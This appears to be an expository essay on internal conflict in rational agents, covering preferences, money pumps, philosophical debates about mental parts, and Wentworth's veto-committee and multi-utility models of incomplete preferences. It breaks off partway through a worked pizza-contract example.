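# Internal Conflict in a Single Rational Agent: Subagents, Diverging Preferences and the Role of the Environment

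## What internal conflict is, and what counts as a subagent

Internal conflict is a state in which parts of a single agent favour different outcomes or actions. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The idea of internal conflict is at least as old as Plato, who divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite because people often want and reject the same thing at the same time. In *You are both one self and many selves*, Roelofs retells Plato's example of Leontius, who loathes the sight of a pile of corpses but wants to look at it, and finally looks while shouting at his own eyes.

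Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses, usually assumes that an agent has one set of preferences. Whether this is compatible with an agent having conflicting parts depends on what "rational" and "part" mean, and defining both words requires some technical setup.

### Preference, utility and the money pump

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". The basic relation is "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y but does not rank Y at least as high as X. It is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other. Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the agent strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive when an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at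 least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure that explained preferences. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure such an amount accurately, and economists later came to treat preferences as basic and utility as a way of representing them. Saying that one agent has two utility functions therefore means that it has two rankings of outcomes, and doesn't imply that it has two streams of pleasure.

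When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If a full meal has utility 10 for an animal, a snack 4 and nothing 0, then a place with an even chance of a full meal or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the animal should pass up a guaranteed snack to go there. An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Rationality here concerns how preferences fit together, whatever they are for. For options with finitely many possible outcomes, Gustafsson (2022) derives the theory in *Money-Pump Arguments* from four conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better) and continuity (no outcome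 is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it outweighs everything else).

The usual argument that an agent's preferences should meet such conditions is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a university dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, and then $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

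An obvious objection is that a candidate who foresees all three offers will pay once for C, which she prefers to A, and refuse the rest. Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. In our example, the dean first asks for a small fee to let her keep A and end the matter. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that, he offers C for A. She would accept the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So the first choice is between A minus a small fee and B, and she pays the fee. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

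*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that money pumps are arguments, not proofs, because their conclusions depend on substantive assumptions that might be false. Gustafsson, for example, assumes that only the options still ahead bear on what it is rational to choose now. An agent that holds itself to an earlier plan rejects this assumption.

### One animal, several explanations

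An animal is both hungry and thirsty, with food a short walk east and water a short walk west. It sets off east, stops, turns, and then stands still. Internal conflict could explain this behavior, but so could several other things.

The animal may have a single utility function in which food and water both count. Suppose eating now is worth 6 to it and drinking now is worth 5. It goes east to the food. Staying thirsty for a while is a drawback, but once the animal has compared the two options, no part of it still favors going west. Davidson (2004) remarks in *Problems of Rationality* that there is something to be said for and against every action, and that people speak of conflict only when both sides are weighty and nearly balanced, so conflict in this everyday sense is just a close trade-off.

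The animal may also hesitate because it does not know whether the waterhole has dried up. Looking from the nearest hill would end that hesitation, but it would not help an animal whose parts disagree about what matters.

If the sums are equal, the animal is indifferent, and one extra mouthful of food on the eastern side is enough to make it go east. Gustafsson uses this sensitivity to distinguish indifference from incomplete preference, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange still cannot compare them when the apple gets slightly worse. Likewise, an animal with incomplete preferences over food and water would be no nearer a decision after the extra mouthful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some of these gaps come only from ignorance, and reflection would fill them in exactly one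 way, while others could be filled in several ways or not at all. An animal can have a gap without being divided, since no part of it need rank food against water. It is safer to infer a gap from a division, since a committee whose members can each veto a change will leave some pairs of options unranked.

Preferences can also simply change. An animal that eats its fill and then walks west to drink has reversed its preference because its condition has changed, but it was never drawn in both directions at once. Time inconsistency is a narrower case, in which an agent plans one thing for a later date but prefers another when that date comes, despite having learned nothing new.

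In the remaining case, two parts work against each other. They apply different standards to the same step at the same time, and progress by one standard is a setback by the other. Suppose one process in the animal scores each step by how much closer it brings food, another scores it by how much closer it brings water, and both have some control over the legs. (Researchers have built artificial learners along these lines, with a module for each bodily need.) The food process moves the animal east, away from the water, and the water process turns it around. After an hour in the middle, the animal is hungrier and thirstier than if it had eaten first and drunk afterwards.

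Behaviour alone seldom settles which of these explanations is right. Aristotle wondered whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink, and later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested this with mice. They kept the mice short of food and water and fixed each mouse's head in front of two equally accessible spouts. The mouse's first lick after a signal odour determined whether it received liquid food or water. The mice chose the same reward in long runs and then suddenly switched, rather than freezing, alternating evenly or satisfying one need completely before the other. When the two needs were roughly in balance, a mouse repeated its last choice more than nine times in ten, and that last choice predicted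 the next one better than the strength of the needs did.

In the mathematical model that fitted the data, these runs come from one overall state, not from two subagents taking turns in control. The state drifts at random across a landscape whose shape depends on hunger and thirst, so it lingers near one goal and occasionally crosses to the other. The recordings also support this interpretation, since about a fifth of the neurons, spread over many regions of the brain, carried information about the coming choice before the odour arrived.

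### Conflict of ends and conflict over action

Two parts of an agent have a conflict of ends when they rank final outcomes differently, and a conflict over action when they recommend different actions now. Either can occur without the other. If the food and the water are in the same clearing, the food process and the water process still have different ends but recommend the same walk. Conversely, two parts might both rank outcomes by whether the animal survives the week, but recommend opposite directions because only one of them registers a drought upstream. Better information would resolve that disagreement but not a conflict of ends, though moving the water might make a conflict of ends harmless.

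Marino's *On essentially conflicting desires* distinguishes contingent conflicts from essential ones. Two desires conflict contingently if some arrangement of the world would satisfy both, as with hunger and thirst, and essentially if no arrangement could, as with a wish to be famous and a wish to be unknown. Marino argues that essential conflicts are common and no worse for the person who has them than contingent ones, which is a reason not to treat them as a special mark of irrationality. The distinction matters here because changing an agent's surroundings can remove only contingent conflicts.

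### Davidson's case for dividing the mind

The best-known modern argument that one mind has parts is in Davidson's 1982 essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality". It begins with how people explain actions. For example, a man exercises because he wants to be healthy and believes that exercise will make him so. The desire and the belief together both cause the action and make it reasonable from his point of view.

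Irrational action breaks this pattern. Davidson borrows from Freud the example of a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the way home it occurs to him that the branch may still endanger someone, so he gets off his tram and goes back to return it to the path. Davidson then supposes that the man judges the trip not worth the time and trouble, but goes anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. The danger gives the man a reason to go, but he also accepts the principle that he ought to act on his best overall judgement. He has already weighed his wish to move the branch and found it outweighed. The wish then causes him to ignore the principle, though it is not a reason against it.

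So one mental state has caused another without being a reason for it. Davidson finds this puzzling within one mind but ordinary between two people. Suppose a gardener who wants a neighbour to come in grows a beautiful flower, and the neighbour craves a look at it and comes in. The gardener's wish caused the craving but was not the neighbour's reason for the craving or for entering. If a single mind has semi-independent parts, each more consistent than the whole, one part can affect another in the same way.

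Davidson pictures these parts as overlapping territories, so that one belief can belong to several, and he does not commit to how many there are or how long they last. His argument for them starts from irrationality. On his account, competing desires do not require a partition, because anyone who has weighed them against each other has already brought them into the same part. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to think that a rational agent has parts.

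Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, doubts that Davidson's argument succeeds. The gardener's wish brings the neighbour in indirectly, by way of the flower, and a desire can work just as indirectly inside an undivided mind, by making the person ignore a principle, which leads to the action. Henden adds that "reason" can mean either the consideration that moves people to act or the one that would justify the act in their own eyes. These need not be the same, and once they are distinguished, no paradox remains for a partition to solve. This seems right as an objection to Davidson's claim that a partition is necessary, but it leaves open whether describing a mind in terms of parts is ever useful.

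### What a part needs in order to count

Philosophers who do believe in mental parts differ widely on what counts as one. On Henden's reading, Davidson holds that a part exists wherever a cluster of beliefs and desires causes something it does not justify, and that the part may last only as long as a single lapse, in which someone acts against her own judgement. Critics reply that saying a part took over only redescribes the lapse.

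Sebastian Gardner requires a subagent to be a cluster of attitudes held together by a more or less permanent goal. Someone at a party might have one cluster built around pleasure and another around achievement, and the desire for one more drink gains strength from the pleasure cluster it joins. Henden grants that minds probably contain such clusters. But if all behaviour comes from some cluster, their existence does not explain why the person acted on the pleasure cluster that evening rather than the achievement one.

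David Pears goes furthest and treats parts as centres of agency that can plan. On his account, the part that favours the drink plans to stop the thought "this would be irrational" from having its normal effect. Henden finds this circular, because the part is supposed to come into existence when the warning thought fails, so it cannot have caused that failure. An older objection is that a part capable of such planning would also be capable of weakness of will, and would need parts of its own. Henden prefers to explain lapses by familiar mechanisms that involve no division: a vivid feature of one option, the pull of a reward close at hand, or the relief of giving in to an unpleasant tension.

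A subagent is a part of an agent that one can usefully describe as having its own preferences, and sometimes its own beliefs. This is close to Gardner's proposal and is a sensible minimal definition for the theory of choice. The preferences must be reasonably stable, because a part that acquires a new preference for each new act explains nothing. Subagents need not have separate beliefs. Hunger and thirst, for example, may share the same beliefs about the terrain. But if subagents do have different beliefs, they can favour different actions even when they share all the same goals. Subagents also need not be able to plan against each other, and claiming that they can requires separate evidence that one part anticipates another and acts to forestall it.

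Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, rejects even a minimal notion of subagents. He writes about addiction and milder conflicts, such as that of a person who vows at breakfast not to watch television and watches it that evening. Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, models such a person's short-range and long-range interests as subagents with conflicting utility functions that play a game against each other. Foxall answers that interests cannot have utility functions. He argues that a person can perform only one behaviour at a time and that the utility function is the outcome of that behaviour, so the person has only one utility function at a time. In his view, the competition is among the rewards and penalties in the person's circumstances and certain tendencies in the nervous system, none of which are agents. He also argues that if the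 breakfast self and the evening self were two persons, neither would be bound by the other's resolutions, and it would be hard to see where the conflict came from.

The argument about continuity is good against anyone who takes the selves to be literally separate people. The argument about utility functions depends on a definition. If a utility function is defined as a summary of what the whole organism does, then only the whole organism has one. But a subagent can instead be a description justified by what it predicts. An observer credits the animal with a food ranking and a water ranking if the pair predicts its behaviour in new layouts, or after a change to one need alone, better than a single ranking of similar simplicity. Foxall concedes much of this. He calls the division into agents a possibly useful "analytical device" and accepts that talk of unobserved thought processes can be justified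 when it helps to predict or change behaviour. The case for attributing beliefs and desires to whole people is no stronger in this respect, since Davidson holds that we do that too in order to organise, explain and predict what they do.

A drawback of this reply is that a supposed subagent may no longer count as one. Richman and colleagues used light to activate thirst neurons in a hungry mouse, which often made it switch from food to water, so thirst can be altered separately. Yet a single drifting state accounts for the choices, so on that evidence the mouse's two needs hardly count as two subagents.

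This understanding of subagents raises three questions. Can an agent be rational, and safe from money pumps, while its parts want different things? Are there rational agents that can only be described correctly as several parts? And what causes an agent's parts to disagree?

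## Describing one agent's choices by several selves

Money pumps like the dean's contracts exploit circular preferences. An agent whose preferences have gaps but no circles can avoid such losses if it handles the gaps carefully, but no single utility function describes it. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that we can describe such an agent as a committee of subagents. Each subagent has a complete ranking, and all of them must agree before the agent gives up what it has for something else.

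### A committee in which every member has a veto

Wentworth's agent chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has. In a diagram with an arrow for each swap the agent would make, no arrow joins pepperoni and mushroom. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting pizza, so the preferences are acyclic, which is all that Wentworth requires of consistent preferences.

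An agent that keeps what it has when it lacks a preference differs from an indifferent agent, which would swap back and forth for free. Incompleteness alone doesn't imply this behavior, because an agent with a gap in its preferences might swap freely across it. Swapping freely is risky. Suppose such an agent swaps a pepperoni pizza with extra cheese for a mushroom pizza, and then swaps that for an ordinary pepperoni pizza. It had no preference against either swap, yet it has lost the extra cheese. An agent that stays put when it has no preference never makes the first swap.

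One could still try to describe the agent with a single set of numbers. If plain cheese gets 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, every arrow leads to a higher number. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function, because a preference implies a higher number but not vice versa. He knew of no standard name for it, but economists have at least two: "Aumann utility", as in Gorno's *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (2017), and "Richter-Peleg utility", as in *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020). The numbers for pepperoni and mushroom could equally be swapped. Wentworth objects that either version suggests a preference the observer has yet to discover, whereas some agents really do prefer to stay where they are.

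A committee of two behaves exactly this way. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. Each pizza is a point in two dimensions, with the pepperoni member's utility first and the mushroom member's second. Plain cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and the pizza with both toppings at (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap only if neither number falls. Going from plain cheese to pepperoni changes the numbers by (+1, 0), so nobody objects. Going from pepperoni to mushroom changes them by (−1, +1), so the pepperoni member vetoes it, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse.

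Nobody can pump money out of this committee. Neither number ever falls, so after any series of swaps each member is at least as well off as at the start. If both members also care about money, they will veto any series of trades that would return them to the same pizza with less money.

### How many members the committee needs

Wentworth claims that a veto committee can represent any acyclic preferences, and the proof is short when there are finitely many options. The options can be listed, usually in several ways, so that each one is below every option the agent prefers to it. The committee has one member for each possible list, who ranks the options by their position on it. If the agent prefers B to A, B is higher on every list, so the whole committee approves swapping A for B. If the agent has no preference between them, some lists put A higher and others put B higher, so someone vetoes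 the swap in either direction.

This committee is often larger than necessary. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences. For the four pizzas it is two, because a single member would have a complete ranking and so would not get stuck between pepperoni and mushroom.

If olives are added as a third topping, the committee needs a third member. Suppose the agent accepts a swap only if the new pizza has every topping that the old one has. It will not give up olives for pepperoni and mushroom, so some member must rank olives alone above those two together. By the same reasoning, some member must rank pepperoni alone above mushroom and olives together. These must be different members, because anyone who held both views would have a circular ranking: olives above pepperoni and mushroom, which is at least as good as pepperoni, which she ranks above mushroom and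 olives, which is at least as good as olives. Each topping therefore needs its own member, and three members are enough. With ten toppings, there are 1,024 possible pizzas and the committee has ten members. With infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many members.

### Hidden state and path dependence

The same device covers agents whose choices depend on how they got where they are. In Wentworth's example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but prefers Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No single ranking of the cities describes this traveller. Wentworth therefore splits New York into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia", which look the same from outside. They differ in hidden state, meaning something inside the system that affects its later choices. Once the observer has split enough states, preferences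 among them no longer depend on the path.

The traveller can't move directly from one version of New York to the other, so its choices can't show a preference between them. Splitting states thus creates gaps in its preferences, and a veto committee can represent preferences with gaps.

Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Economists have long known that a market need not behave like one large investor with a utility function, which they call the nonexistence of a representative agent. The hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Suppose a market consists of one trader who invests only in farmland and another who invests only in mines, each with $100. In one history, good harvests bring the first trader another $100. In another, the mines bring the second trader another $100. Prices then return to their original level in both histories. The market has $200 in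 farmland and $100 in mines in the first history, and the reverse in the second. An observer who sees only the prices would see the market hold different portfolios under the same conditions.

The two outcomes are the points (200, 100) and (100, 200). Neither is higher on both dimensions, as with pepperoni and mushroom. The market will never move from one to the other by itself, because the trader who would lose $100 will not agree.

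Markets can be more flexible than the pizza committee because traders can pay one another to agree to an outside trade. Suppose an outsider offers an acre that the farm trader values at $60 in return for a mining share that the mine trader values at $50. The mine trader would veto giving up her share for nothing, but if the farm trader pays her $55, both gain. Under Wentworth's rule, the market accepts an outside trade if some internal arrangement leaves every trader at least as well off.

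### Unanimity about gambles

*Why Subagents?* leaves out uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that an efficient, path-dependent system under uncertainty would look like a committee of Bayesian expected utility maximisers (agents that use the rules of probability to update their beliefs on evidence), but he called this a wide-open problem. Economists had proved a similar result fifteen years earlier for an agent that knows the odds and whose preferences do not depend on its path.

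This work began with Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even as a standard for rational agents. He imagined someone who prefers cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but prefers the gamble to cocoa when the chances are reversed. He saw no reason why rationality should require this person to have an exact break-even point in between. Without completeness, he could still derive a utility function for gambles, but only the one-way kind that Wentworth calls weak. In a correction, Aumann (1964) acknowledged that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. The theorem does hold when a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences, which amounts to a finite committee.

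The result that gives the whole committee is due to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They kept the standard conditions on preferences over lotteries, including transitivity, independence and continuity, and dropped completeness. An agent's preferences then meet the conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

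p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation. If U contains a single function, this is ordinary expected utility theory. If it contains several, the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when all of them agree.

Choices involving gambles can distinguish committees that make the same choices among sure things. Suppose the two pizza lovers are offered, in place of a pepperoni pizza, a lottery with a two-thirds chance of both toppings and a one-third chance of plain cheese. The lottery's expected utilities are (2/3, 2/3), compared with (1, 0) for the pepperoni pizza, so the pepperoni member vetoes it. A second committee assigns utilities of (0, 0) to plain, (2, 1) to pepperoni, (1, 2) to mushroom and (3, 3) to both. It makes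 the same choices among the four pizzas as the first committee, but it accepts the lottery, which is worth (2, 2) to its members, compared with (2, 1) for the pepperoni pizza.

Even choices over gambles do not reveal how many members the committee has. If a third member joins the original two, and her utility for each pizza is the average of theirs, she approves every swap that both of them approve, so her veto never makes a difference. A committee of two can therefore make the same choices over every possible gamble as a committee of two hundred. As Leonetti (2022) explains in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, the theorem identifies the set of utility functions only up to rescaling, adding constants, mixing and taking limits, none of which changes any preference.

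Leonetti also shows that the representation has limits. He considers lotteries that each involve finitely many outcomes, drawn from some larger set. If that set is finite or countably infinite (its members can be listed one after another), every preference that meets the conditions can be represented by a committee. If the set is uncountable, some of these preferences cannot. If the agent's preferences need not be transitive or continuous, a more complicated voting rule replaces unanimity. The members form several overlapping groups, and a lottery needs at least one supporter in each.

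Committee members can have the same ends and still disagree about what to do. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in tastes from indecisiveness in beliefs. An animal with indecisive beliefs might put the chance of finding water over the hill anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent. Suppose two members both value that water at 10 and a sure sip here at 5. The member who uses the lower figure values the walk at 3 and votes to stay, while the member who uses the higher one values it at 7 and votes to go. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) develops a model of this type with two selves, an optimist and a pessimist. Together they can rank any two sure outcomes, and they get stuck only when outcomes are uncertain. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, allows probabilities and utilities to vary together, so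 members can disagree about both facts and values.

### When the menu changes the choice

Some behaviour doesn't look like a gap. In a well-known example, a diner chooses chicken from a menu of steak and chicken, but steak when the menu also has frog's legs. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that an option chosen from a menu is also chosen from every smaller menu that contains it. When an agent picks exactly one option from every possible menu, a single ordering explains all its choices if and only if they meet this condition.

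Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many orderings it takes to explain behaviour that violates it. In their scheme, each choice must be the best available according to at least one ordering, and different menus may use different orderings. For the diner, two are enough:

| Menu | Choice | Ordering that explains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
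| Steak, chicken, frog's legs | Steak | Steak, then chicken, then frog's legs |
| Steak, chicken | Chicken | Frog's legs, then chicken, then steak |
| Chicken, frog's legs | Chicken | Steak, then chicken, then frog's legs |
| Chicken, frog's legs | Frog's legs | Frog's legs, then chicken, then steak |
| Steak, frog's legs | Steak | Steak, then chicken, then frog's legs |
| Steak, frog's legs | Frog's legs | Frog's legs, then chicken, then steak |

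The last four rows show both choices the diner could make from each of the two remaining menus. The same pair of orderings fits all of these choices, so none of them could contradict it.

In general, N − 1 orderings are enough to explain any choice function on N options. The proof starts with an option b that the agent does not choose from the full menu. For each other option, there is an ordering with that option first and b second. If the agent chooses some option a other than b, the ordering with a first explains the choice. If it chooses b, the menu must lack at least one option x, and the ordering with x first and b second explains the choice. The proof does not require the behaviour to make sense, so N − 1 orderings would explain even choices fixed by rolling a die for each menu.

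Kalai and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by the smallest number of orderings that suffices, with fewer being better. They also prove that the proportion of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 orderings can explain tends to zero as the number of options, N, grows. So if three orderings explain all of someone's choices among a hundred options, that regularity is very unlikely to be an accident.

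The number of orderings needed to describe a person's choices is still a poor count of their motives. Kalai and colleagues describe a person who does the most moral thing available unless it would leave them below some minimum level of self-interest, in which case they do what is best for themselves. Describing these choices takes two orderings. If the person instead does the most moral thing available when it reaches some minimum moral standard, and otherwise does what is best for themselves, one ordering is enough, even though the description still mentions two motives. That ordering puts the options that meet the standard first, ranked by morality, and then the rest, ranked by self-interest.

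In other cases, the method counts too many selves. Some people take the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. Each is one person weighing two ordinary considerations, but explaining the habit over 16 options takes four orderings, because the number required is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, rounded up. Explaining a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale takes more than 40 orderings, and at most 91, when there are 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed motives, which the voter tries to balance every time, may be a better explanation. Their method can't represent this because it allows only one ordering to govern each choice. The number of selves an observer finds therefore depends on how the observer assumes the selves combine.

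### When several selves can explain anything

In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) study models in which a person's choice from a menu results from combining several selves' utility functions, in a way that can depend on the menu. They show that even a theory that fully specifies the combining rule typically has no testable implications unless it also limits the number of selves, because with enough selves it can fit whatever the person does.

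The working paper *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008) gives an upper bound on the number of selves needed to explain a person's choices. It measures how far those choices depart from rational choice, in effect by counting mistakes. Under a further condition called scale invariance (roughly, that the units in which the selves measure utility do not matter), five selves, or "reasons", per mistake are generically sufficient, which means in all but exceptional cases. Three mistakes, for example, require at most fifteen selves. The bound helps readers judge a theory that uses only a few selves. Explaining thirty mistakes with two selves is impressive because the theory could easily have failed, whereas 150 selves are almost always enough to explain that many.

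More structured theories have a different problem. In a doctoral thesis that includes a chapter written with Alfio Giarlotta and Stephen Watson, Petralia reports that the share of possible choice behaviour explained by the known models of bounded rationality (rationality within limits of attention, memory or computing power) shrinks to zero as the number of options grows. This is a strength if people's behaviour falls within that small share, because a model that rules out almost all possible behaviour is very informative when it fits.

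Wentworth's veto committee is somewhere in between. It excludes some behavior, because no veto committee will pay for each step of a cycle, but hidden states weaken this restriction. Take the job candidate who paid $60 to end up with her original contract. An observer could say that "contract A before any swaps" and "contract A after three swaps" are different states. She then never returns to the same state, and some committee will represent what she did. Wentworth splits a state only when the agent's later choices depend on how it got there, and that rule would leave her cycle in place. But an observer who may add hidden states at will can explain away any money pump. A claim that an agent is a veto committee therefore has content only if there are independent reasons to believe in the hidden states. There are such reasons with a market, where anyone with access to the accounts can look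 up who owns what.

### From "can be described as" to "contains"

If a committee of modest size fits a person's choices, one might argue that the person contains several selves. The argument would be that people's behaviour is efficient enough to be free of cycles, at least most of the time, but is also path-dependent, so no single utility function over outward circumstances describes it. Since a veto committee can represent any behaviour of this kind, people would therefore consist of many subagents that negotiate with one another.

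Wentworth gives some support for the claims about behaviour. Evolution and market competition tend to eliminate systems that waste resources, but they don't select against path dependence as such, and human behaviour seems full of it. He concludes that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee in most situations. This empirical hypothesis is reasonable, though it might be false, since people do sometimes choose in circles. The last step is the problem, because the theorem proves only that a committee with the same choices exists as a mathematical object. Inferring a committee inside the person requires a further premise, which the theorem doesn't support, that whatever chooses like a committee contains its members.

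There is also good reason to doubt it, because incomplete preferences have several ordinary causes. One is missing information, as with the animal that isn't sure about the water. Another is limited computation. Leonetti mentions a car buyer weighing price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. If she has never worked out how much money a given improvement in safety is worth to her, she might follow a simple rule and switch to another car only if it is at least as good on all four. She would then choose as a four-member committee would if each member had a veto, but she is one person applying one rule, and no part of her cares only about fuel. Preferences can also look incomplete when they are complete but the observer knows only some of them, a case that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) distinguish from genuine indecision.

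Avoiding exploitation doesn't require a committee either. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent with one process and one memory that refuses any action that, together with its earlier ones, would amount to a sure loss. This agent is no easier to exploit than the committee. It may trade pepperoni with extra cheese for mushroom, but if someone then offers it ordinary pepperoni for the mushroom, it remembers the extra cheese and refuses.

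A defender of the committee model can reply that it was only meant to describe behaviour, which is how economists already treat ordinary utility functions. On this view, the car buyer is not a counterexample, because a committee does describe her choices.

This is a good reply, but if the committee is only a description of choices, then only conclusions about choices carry over to the agent, not conclusions about the members. Real committee members can bargain, form alliances or deceive one another, but a car buyer's four criteria cannot. The distinction affects Wentworth's own later work. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he gave up his earlier claim because members of such a committee could gain by making contracts with each other. Real traders can sign contracts, but if the members are only a way of describing someone's choices, anyone applying the contract argument has to explain what in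 the agent would sign them.

Conversely, choices that fit a single ranking do not show that an agent is undivided. An agent may have several working parts and still choose as if it had one utility function, either because the parts want the same thing or because some mechanism gives their preferences fixed weights. Arrow's theorem is the best-known result on what such mechanisms can and cannot do.

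### What evidence beyond choices could decide

Kalai and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen's view that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without "referring to something external to choice behavior". Sen explains that the diner takes frog's legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen, where the steak is worth ordering. The menu changes what the diner knows, but not the diner's aims. To check this, one could tell the diner how good the kitchen is before handing over a two-item menu. If the diner then orders steak, there was no conflict between two selves.

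More generally, gaps with different causes should close under different conditions. Better information should close a gap that comes from ignorance, and more time or a calculator should close one that comes from limited computation. If the agent knows all the relevant facts, has thought the choice through and is still stuck, a conflict of ends becomes more likely, though not certain, because even an undivided agent can have gaps.

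Experiments that change one supposed part and leave the others alone are more informative. If the pizza agent has a pepperoni part and a mushroom part, removing its appetite for pepperoni should make it accept mushroom in place of pepperoni while still refusing the reverse. A single-process model could also be adjusted to give this result, but the committee model predicts it in advance. However, the experiment on hungry and thirsty mice showed that an experimenter may be able to alter one need separately even when a single overall state governs the choice. The case for subagents would be stronger with evidence that each part also evaluates options by its own standard before the agent acts.

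Erasing the record of past trades is another way to tell the two agents apart. Without that record, a trader can get the agent that relies on its history to give up its extra cheese in two swaps. The committee still refuses the first swap, because it decides whether to veto each one without looking at past trades.

The most direct approach is to examine the agent's internal structure. Wentworth imagines an AI that receives a complete scan of a person's neural connections and calculates the preferences they embody. It might find one general-purpose optimiser with roughly one utility function, or several optimisers that pursue different things and negotiate. Wentworth suspects that neither picture is complete but would bet that the second is much closer to the truth. His theorem gives no particular reason to favour the second, because either structure could produce the same choices.

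Even a rough count of the parts would help if a full scan is not possible. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information on the number of selves, whether the selves are different people or parts of one person. A couple choosing a flat has two members, so a theory of how couples decide can fail if it would need a third person to explain their choice. When one person chooses a flat, researchers have to get the number from something other than the choices the theory is supposed to explain.

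## The argument that a rational agent would merge its subagents

A veto committee avoids losses because it accepts a swap only if no member objects. For the same reason, it sometimes passes up trades that would leave every member better off. Wentworth at first saw nothing wrong with this. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded him that capable members would find a way to get those gains, and Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* The members would sign a contract, after which a single utility function would describe the whole agent. If this argument is right, a rational agent that starts out divided has a reason to merge its subagents.

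### A contract about pizza

Two people, John and David, share one pizza. Both like plain cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the toppings in between:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David occasionally get an offer to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto it. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they accept an offer to trade mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes going from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes going from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they rank pepperoni above mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either.

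Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with this pattern strongly incomplete. No utility function fits them if having no preference between two options means they have equal utility. Anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni must have higher utility than mushroom.

Both men would like to switch from mushroom to pepperoni, but their two vetoes block the route through anchovy. If John sometimes allowed a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David sometimes allowed one from anchovy to pepperoni, the pair would end up with less mushroom and more pepperoni.

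Suppose they start with mushroom with probability 3/4 and anchovy with probability 1/4, and then get one offer, which is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. While both vetoes stand, they only ever swap mushroom for pepperoni, which happens with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. If they both dropped the two vetoes that block the route, John would lose, because the chance to go from mushroom to anchovy, which he dislikes, has probability 1/4, while the chance to go from anchovy to pepperoni has probability only 1/12.

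They can solve this by randomising John's concession. David always drops his veto on going from anchovy to pepperoni, while John drops his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy with probability 1/3, decided by a random draw when they sign. John's concession then adds 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 to the probability of anchovy and David's subtracts 1/12, leaving it unchanged.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
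| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 21/12 | 24/12 |
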